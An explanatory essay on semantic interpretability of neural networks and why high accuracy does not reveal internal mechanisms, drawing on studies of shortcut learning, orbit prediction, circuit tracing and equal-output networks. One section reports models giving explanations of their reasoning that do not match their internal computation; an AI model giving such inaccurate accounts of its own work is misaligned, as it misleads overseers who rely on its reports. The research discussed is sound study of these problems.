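# Semantic interpretability of deep neural networks and how it differs from behavioural accuracy

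## What it means to read a neural network

Semantic interpretability is the attempt to find out what the internal states of a trained neural network stand for, in terms that people can read and test. A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Networks recognise images, translate languages and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers mostly judge them by supplying inputs with known right answers and counting how often the outputs match. A network can score very high on such tests while nobody knows what happens between input and output. Semantic interpretability is part of a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program without its source code.

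### A network small enough to read

A network consists of units, or neurons, in successive layers. The first layer holds the input, the last produces the output, and the ones between are the hidden layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function, according to Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

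activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector.

Suppose a network detects an edge between two neighbouring patches of an image. Its inputs are the brightness of the left patch, L, and the right patch, R, each between 0 and 1. Hidden unit A has weights 1 and −1, so it computes max(0, L − R). Hidden unit B has the opposite weights and computes max(0, R − L). The output unit adds the two activations, and a sum above 0.5 counts as an edge. With L = 0.9 and R = 0.2, the hidden vector is (0.7, 0) and the output is 0.7, so the network detects an edge. Swapping the patches changes the hidden vector to (0, 0.7) but not the output. With L = 0.6 and R = 0.5, the output is 0.1, so the network detects no edge.

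The weights stay the same in all three cases, but the activations change. In a real network, training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Anyone can read the edge detector because it has only six weights. Freeborn's demonstration network, which learns the shape of a small hilly surface, has 697 adjustable numbers, and the networks behind current applications have millions or billions. Researchers with access to such a network can look up every number, rerun any calculation exactly and alter any step of it, but they still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare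 this low-level knowledge to that of a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can manipulate each atom. They point out that it is not obvious how to use such knowledge to predict and control the system as a whole.

### What an accuracy score covers

Behavioural accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network gives the right output. Test inputs are examples left out of the training data, so memorising that data does not raise the accuracy. If the edge detector gives the right output for 970 of 1,000 new pairs of patches, its behavioural accuracy is 97%.

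Accuracy is calculated without examining the hidden layers. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that networks with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5% can still differ internally. Equally accurate networks can also differ in how easy they are to read. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, then tried to tell which digit each output unit stood for from the pattern of connections alone. Networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, classified the digits as well as networks with standard training. However, the attempt to identify the output units succeeded every time for the dropout networks and 38% of the time for the standard ones, where guessing would give 10%.

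### Outputs, representations and operations

We can ask what a network outputs, what its internal states represent, and what operations it performs on them. The edge detector outputs "edge" or "no edge". Unit A represents how much brighter the left patch is than the right, and unit B represents how much brighter the right patch is than the left. The network performs two subtractions, sets negative results to zero, adds the two values, and compares the sum with 0.5.

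Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, name the two questions about a network's internals. Semantic interpretation concerns which properties a network represents and how these contribute to its behaviour, such as whether an image model represents spatial relations or a language model represents grammatical dependencies. Algorithmic interpretation concerns which operations the network performs on its representations. One of their examples is a circuit (a small set of components that together carry out a task) that continues repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds the earlier "Durs" and copies the "ley" that followed. A researcher can describe that procedure in full without knowing whether anything in the network represents a surname or a family.

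An account of the operations can also be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly. For example, someone might describe the edge detector as picking out the larger brightness and subtracting the smaller. The outputs would match, because the larger brightness minus the smaller equals the sum of A and B, but no unit in the network picks out the larger brightness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this account behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps do not match the network's.

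Davies and Khakzar compare studying only a network's outputs to behaviourism, the dominant school of academic psychology in the 1950s and early 1960s. Behaviourists held that stimulus and response could explain human behaviour without reference to internal mental states. Behaviourism could not explain how people acquire language, learn concepts or hold things in working memory, so psychologists turned to mental representation and information processing. Davies and Khakzar argue that most deep learning research still rests on the behaviourist assumption. They even class some explanation methods as behaviourist, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to an output but don't show what happens in between.

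The comparison with behaviourism probably fits the methods better than the people who use them. An engineer who reports an accuracy score need not think the hidden layers are irrelevant, the way a strict behaviourist thought mental states were. Behaviour is also evidence about inner workings, provided that one looks at more than the score. For this reason, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic study misleading, and recommend mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. GPT-4, an older language model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Since 30 is more common in written text, the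 errors suggest that the frequency of an answer affects the output even when it should not matter. An average over all the lists would have hidden this pattern. The errors cannot identify the internal states responsible, however, and *Position* (2026), a paper in defence of behavioural tests, proposes using tests to find patterns worth explaining and internal study to find out how the network produces them.

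Both papers on language models and minds borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine. The top level is what the machine computes and why. In Marr's example, a cash register performs addition because addition follows the rules shoppers expect, such as that the order of the goods makes no difference to the total. The middle level is how the machine computes it. The register represents prices in Arabic numerals and adds the rightmost digits first, carrying where necessary. The bottom level is the physical device, and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Each level can be implemented in many ways at the level below, so knowing that a machine adds correctly is not enough to determine how it adds.

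Davies and Khakzar place both their kinds of interpretation at the middle level, with semantic interpretation covering the representations and algorithmic interpretation covering the algorithm. They point out that without interpretation one can describe this level only trivially, by calling the activation vectors the representations and the whole calculation the algorithm. Ku and colleagues instead put the study of units and circuits at the bottom level and keep the middle one for inferences from behaviour, such as error patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the bottom level of a network is already known almost completely, since it consists of matrix multiplications on hardware. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the level depends on what one is claiming. Measurements of single units and well-designed tests of a network's errors can both support claims about what the network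 represents.

Marr also warned against studying only a system's internals. He compared a scientist who hopes to explain perception from neurons alone to one who examines feathers to find out how birds fly, without first learning any aerodynamics. Someone who recorded every activation of the edge detector without knowing that L and R were brightnesses would likewise struggle to understand what it does.

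### The word "semantic"

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, approach semantic interpretability through counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might be told that £45,000 would have been enough. The same calculation on an image classifier produces tiny changes to scattered pixels that flip the label but don't explain it. The two cases are mathematically the same, but they argue that an income means something to the person who wants the explanation, while a pixel value does not. They therefore want to find meaning in the hidden layers. In their hypothetical example, one unit generally activates for hubcaps, and an image labelled "building" with that unit at 0.32 would have been labelled "car" had it been at 0.87.

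Browne and Swift observe that researchers use "semantic" in two ways. Some apply it to any internal division of the world, whether or not a person could make sense of it. Others apply it only to divisions that humans find meaningful, such as whiskers and paws in a picture of a cat. A network that sorted photographs by a texture statistic that people have no name for would have semantics only in the first sense. Browne and Swift note that early deep-learning papers assumed the second kind would appear by itself, because a hard problem seemed to require intelligible intermediate steps, but that no one had reliably shown this. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) uses the narrower sense, matching human concepts with vectors in a network's activation space. A researcher needs both senses, because the goal is a description in human terms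 but the network's own divisions may have no human name.

The term "semantic interpretability" once covered much more than neural networks. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) surveyed its use across all of AI in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, including in decision rules and fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with vague terms such as "tall" or "warm". Fuzzy-logic researchers had worried for years about whether the verbal labels in a system's rules meant the same thing to its users as they did in its calculations. In this older usage, interpretability depends on what users understand. In one test described in the survey, people try to pick out the word that doesn't belong in "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet". If they find it easily, the group is considered coherent and counts as interpretable.

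Silva and colleagues cite evidence that a model can predict well and still be hard to interpret. In a comparison of three topic models, programs that sort documents by theme, the best predictor was the one whose topics people found hardest to interpret. They also cite a finding that people prefer simple explanations to more likely ones. That finding is useful for designing explanations for users, the focus of their survey. It is also a reason for caution for anyone who wants to know what a network is doing, because an explanation may satisfy its audience and still be false.

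### A working definition

Researchers aim to read a network's internal states. They have read a state when they have described its content in human-readable terms, the network uses that content to produce its outputs, and some possible result would have shown the description to be false.

Content is what a state stands for. Machine-learning papers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", but Williams and colleagues keep the word for internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and the first condition needs that stricter sense. (What gives a state one content rather than another is an old dispute in philosophy, and the philosopher David Chalmers further separates the reading of concepts from the reading of beliefs and goals.)

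The second condition excludes information that is present but that the network does not use. Suppose we add a hidden unit C to the edge detector that computes L + R and has an output weight of zero. Its activation tracks total brightness perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. In contrast, if we set A to zero when L = 0.9 and R = 0.2, the network no longer detects the edge. *Use and usability* (2026) requires such deliberate changes to internal states, called interventions, before a state that correlates with a concept counts as a genuine representation of it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise expects that strengthening or suppressing an internal feature will change the behaviour associated with the concept.

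The rival reading that A stands for "the left patch is bright" illustrates the third condition. It fits the first example, where L was 0.9, but fails when both patches are at 0.9, because A is then zero. A reading that no such case could contradict would be worthless, however natural it sounded. Confidence in a reading is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people named what features of image models respond to, and some of the names they gave confidently were inaccurate.

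Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a requirement that is easy to confuse with this one. They hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, so the state itself can be wrong, not just the researcher. The two requirements are connected in practice. If we force A to 0.7 while both patches are at 0.5, the network's output indicates an edge where there is none. We should expect this mistake if A stands for a brighter left patch, and its absence would have been evidence against that reading.

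### Two senses of understanding

In discussions of interpretability, "understanding" can mean the researcher's understanding of the network or the network's own grasp of its subject, such as chess, grammar or protein folding. On the first, Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a common view in the philosophy of science that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. On the second, Freeborn uses a deliberately undemanding definition, crediting a system with understanding if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities in its subject, has a stable connection to that subject, and supports reliable predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks that current networks often have it in a fractured form made up of locally reliable pieces.

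A network's understanding of its subject and a researcher's understanding of the network can each exist without the other. A program that only stores its training examples understands nothing by Freeborn's standard, yet a researcher can understand it completely. A network might also have an excellent model of its subject that no researcher can yet read. The two are still related, because one way to find out whether a network understands something is to look inside it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) does this, starting with internal features that work like concepts by bringing varied appearances of one thing under a single representation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) prefers to avoid the word "understands" because asking whether a network "understands" its input invites misunderstanding. It asks instead whether the network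 has built a model of the world, which an experiment can settle.

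## How right answers can rest on the wrong basis

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to train and compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small tag naming the source of the photograph, which pictures of other things mostly lack. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that one classifier with an excellent test score relied mainly on this tag to recognise horses. Their heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to its decisions were brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was, rather than on the horse. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

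This classifier was an older kind of program, not a deep network. A deep network trained on the same photographs used the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. However, it also relied on a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, because the padding around an aeroplane was usually plain blue.

The study's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the classifier's reliance on the tags, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. A finite test doesn't show what a network will do on other kinds of input, or what it relies on in the inputs it gets right. A harder problem is that networks can agree on every possible input and still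 differ internally. "Understanding" here mostly means the network's grasp of its subject.

Much larger models have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on benchmark questions about images, but left out the images. On every benchmark, every model still scored more than half of what it scored with the images. A small model trained only on the text of questions and answers even beat the leading models and human radiologists on a set of questions about chest scans. Some of those questions may not have needed the image. But *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test with 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text, and most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mainly because it sensibly refused to answer.

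### Predicting orbits without Newton

In the horse example, researchers discovered the wrong basis largely by luck. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a subject where physicists already know the right basis. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very precisely from the elliptical shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of gravitation that also applies to problems Kepler's rules don't cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law.

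They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values, which gave them 20 billion tokens, the units their network takes in and predicts. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, which means they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming each planet would stay where it was.

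According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's outputs were positions, not forces, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task. If it had already worked out gravity, it should have needed only a few examples. They began with our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits. The network's predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on another 1,000. They drew five samples of the predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, a search for a formula that fits the numbers.

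The five samples gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. In another, it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which rises and falls repeatedly as a planet moves away. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues tried a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the formula search did not cause the wrong formulas.

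When a star is far heavier than its planet, the planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the test may seem unfair because the network could not have worked out that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to learn. They also trained a new network on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses. This time the formula was m₁/eʳ, which correctly makes the force weaker with distance but isn't Newton's law. A broader test used 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network's answers were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

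Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules and not a single law. They found something similar with networks trained on records of the board game Othello, which chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept track of roughly as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move, which was all its training rewarded.

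Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbital failure to the rounding. At the start of training, the network has no information that value 3,000 lies next to value 3,001, so it has to learn the layout of space from examples. Vafa's network had learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates from a simpler simulation, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then applied probes, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

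The networks with long histories also predicted orbits better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks on accuracy would therefore have picked the one further from Newton. Liu and colleagues call the other network Newtonian, which goes a little beyond their evidence, because a probe cannot show that the network uses the force. The force might have no effect on the output, like unit C in the edge detector. Ellipses are a reasonable basis for predicting orbits, since planets do move in ellipses, but they don't justify concluding that the network has learned gravity and could predict, say, what happens when a passing star pulls a planet off course.

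### When a model explains itself

Asking a language model how it reached an answer seems to be an easier way to find out what the answer rests on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59 by building a replacement model, an approximate copy made of features that are easier to interpret, and working out which features drove which others.

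The model split the problem into two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits. It had in effect memorised the single-digit addition table, so a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

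When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as it said. But in the paths they traced, it doesn't carry a 1, and the 9 in 95 comes from a rough estimate of the whole sum.

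Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe carrying. Its method of adding came from many small adjustments to the weights, and nothing in that process required the method to match the explanations.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the replacement model captures the original imperfectly. The evidence for the last-digit path is still good, because they tested it by intervening on a different task. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the relevant sum was 36 + 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction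 changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The evidence that the model never carries a 1 is weaker, because an incomplete trace could have missed that step.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore one more output, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. The error can be hard to spot because the explanation may describe a valid method, as the reply about carrying did for adding 36 and 59. The same problem affects studies that use explanations to find out how a model reached its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) covers puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid of coloured squares. In one setting, when OpenAI's o3 model produced the correct grid, it stated the intended rule 72.3% of the time, an unintended rule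 that also worked 19.2% of the time, and an incorrect rule 8.5% of the time. When it stated an incorrect rule, either it had solved the puzzle some other way or it misreported the rule it had used, and we cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

Models might have some real access to their own internal states, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions even some positive results. Models can learn to explain their own internals better than other models can, but the paper attributes this to the architecture, since another model would first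 have to translate the activations into its own format. A model can also describe itself accurately without access to its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer only because it was trained to say so.

### The reply from better testing

One can reply that these examples show only that the tests were bad. A test with a few untagged horses and tagged cars would have revealed that the horse classifier relied on the tag. The study of orbits is also a behavioural test, since Vafa and colleagues never examined the network's activations. They studied behaviour partly because the mechanisms of large networks are hard to understand, and partly because understanding them may not let us predict how a network will behave on new data. This reply is strong, and recent benchmarks add further support for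 it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but keep the task the same. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

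Some drop is unavoidable with 16 chances to fail. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question, and different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 failed attempts. Some errors suggest what a model relied on. An AI judge classified about 8% of wrong answers as cases where the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail.

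Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail, so these figures do not measure reliability in everyday use. They also do not compare models with people, because individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly but did not have to get 16 in a row right.

A model that fails on a fair variant of a question does not have the ability reliably, whatever its average score. Tests can also rule out a particular shortcut once someone has thought of it. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for giveaway cues in medical questions about images and assembled a set of 1,000 questions with fewer of them. Accuracy fell to 5% when models had only the text, and to 12% when they had only the answer options. If a model did well on this set with the images, those cues could hardly explain its score.

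The difficulty comes when nobody knows which variation to test. Suppose a body circles a centre at distance 1, and the pull that holds it there is also 1. A force of 1/r² would give that pull, but so would a force equal to r. More observations of the same circle could never distinguish these two laws, but a single observation at distance 2 would, because the forces there are 1/4 and 2. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) concludes that we can certify that a model has recovered a law only relative to experiments that could distinguish that law from its rivals. Physicists can often list the rivals, but almost anything in a photograph could be one, and 20 details that may each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations.

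Lapuschkin and colleagues thought of cutting out the tag because the heatmaps highlighted that corner. They missed the aeroplane padding when they checked heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. In both cases, a simple behavioural test was then enough to confirm the suspicion. Examining how a network reaches its decisions can therefore suggest which tests to run, but researchers still need good guesses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who use probes have to know in advance what to look for, and they found the ellipses because they had thought of Kepler.

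## How identical behaviour can come from different inner workings

Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari exposed the horse classifier, and one observation at a new distance can separate two laws of gravity. Suppose, though, that a test covered every possible input. We would know everything about what the network outputs, but perhaps not how it works. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

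1. Networks that give the same output for every input can still differ inside.
2. Some questions about a network concern what happens inside it.
3. So where such networks differ, no amount of input-output data can answer those questions.

The argument is about the researcher's understanding of the network. Its best-known ancestor, however, is about whether a machine can itself think.

### A machine that looks up its replies

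In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could, in principle, list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

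This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it produces. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

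Block accepts that intelligent beings could process information differently from humans. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently. His argument requires only that some kind of processing rules out intelligence, and he thinks looking up stored replies does. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

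Interpretability researchers can leave that dispute unresolved, because they need only the simpler point that a reader cannot tell from a transcript of the conversation whether the replies came from a list.

In practice, we can rule out the list because of its size. If the person chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the machine would need to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A network with a few billion weights could not store them, so if it replies well to a vast range of new remarks, it must be using a more compact method. We can therefore learn something about a network's inner workings by combining its behaviour with its size, but we still can't tell which of the many compact methods it uses.

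### Two networks that add

Two tiny networks show how different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. Each network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hidden unit passes on its sum unchanged.

Network A: h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, output = h₁ + h₂

Network B: h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, output = h₁

On the input (3, 1), A's hidden vector is (3, 1) and B's is (4, 2), but both networks output 4, and they agree on every other input too. None of B's hidden units computes x₁, and its second unit doesn't affect the output because that unit's output weight is zero. Setting the second hidden unit to zero therefore lowers A's output from 4 to 3 but leaves B's at 4. B adds the two inputs before its last step, while A adds them during that step. A complete list of inputs and outputs wouldn't reveal this difference, because it would be the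 same for both networks.

A probe would still recover x₁ perfectly from B's hidden layer, because adding the two hidden units and halving the result gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If we delete the second unit, the outputs stay the same but x₁ can no longer be recovered, because a hidden activation of 4 could come from (3, 1) or (2, 2). Networks with identical outputs can therefore differ both in how their hidden layers arrange information and in how much of it they keep.

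In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied two-layer networks of this simple kind mathematically and simulated more realistic ones. They found that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, and can also share a representation while computing different functions. For example, changing A's output weights to 1 and −1 leaves its hidden layer the same but makes it subtract.

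*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues' finding, but "function" has a different meaning in each paper. In the proof, it means what someone could work out from the hidden layer, and both the sum and the difference can be worked out from A's. For Braun and colleagues, it means what the network actually outputs. In both papers, similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations. According to the proof, this is because a network has to keep only what its task requires, so two networks can discard different details.

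### One skull, two networks

These examples show that such differences are possible, but someone designed them for that purpose. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) looks for such differences in networks that nobody designed by hand. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues could also draw each hidden neuron by colouring every pixel according to the neuron's activation there. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

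The first skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next generation. Many users had no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its calculation. For the second network, they used the same layout, set the weights at random and trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, to reproduce the first network's colours. The two networks' pictures look identical.

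The two networks produce the same image of a skull, but the pictures of their neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and lasts through the later ones. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull and others to its eyes, nose or mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The conventionally trained network contains many more patterns, which are irregular and mostly look nothing like a skull. The left and right sides of its pictures match only at the output, after 12 layers.

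Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the conventional network, changing a weight smears or warps the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The published examples show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues describe them as typical and released the full set.

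"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" describes the conventional network as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job separately. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. The paper's hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, perhaps even in the largest models.

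No single unit of network B is x₁, but a simple combination of its units is. The conventional skull network might likewise be as orderly as the evolved one, but in combinations the researchers hadn't examined. Kumar and colleagues tested this by drawing combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The conventional network still looked disordered, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. The conventional network is therefore unlikely to be equally orderly, although no one can check every possible combination.

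A more serious limit is the networks' size. Each one turns three numbers into a colour and draws a single picture, whereas current language models have billions of weights and learn from a large share of the internet. Learning that skulls are symmetric does little to help a network that only has to draw one skull, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the two halves.

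One piece of evidence from large models is uneven behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for different kinds of object would explain this, but so would a single unreliable mechanism. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, which might mean that its arithmetic is unified or only that its training covered more cases.

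*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, rather than fractured ones, on this kind of task, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's activations, and penalised the other network when its activations were hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as a conventionally trained one, but its neurons were much more regular. Different inner arrangements can therefore produce nearly the same picture, and the training method affects which one a network ends up with.

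### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The skull comparison relies on judging by eye how orderly pictures of neurons are. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured differences between networks, beginning with a pair they built. Both networks track whether a number of signals is odd or even (parity), and both make occasional random errors. The four units in one network feed signals back to each other, while signals in the other pass along a chain in one direction only.

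If we set the input and read the output two steps later, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability, so even a million trials would provide no evidence about which network we had. If we recorded a single unit inside the network one step before the output, about 17 trials would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units would reduce that to about four trials. The outputs match only at that delay, so reading them at another time might distinguish the networks. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay we choose, any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that matches it at that delay.

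In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their activations back into the next step. The task was to classify the number of 1s so far as odd or even. To find which hidden units carried the answer, they ran a network on two sequences and copied the activations of a few units from the second run into the first. If the output changed to the answer for the second sequence, those units carried it. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks had 100% accuracy, but the circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

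Researchers found similar variation in Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Its developers released ten training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One head was enough to carry the answer in two of the runs, four runs needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set that the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer for 99.4% of the sentences in one run and 23.6% in another. The way the model finds the answer can also change within one run. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from training step 20,000 onwards, while the share of sentences for which the best head carried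 the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

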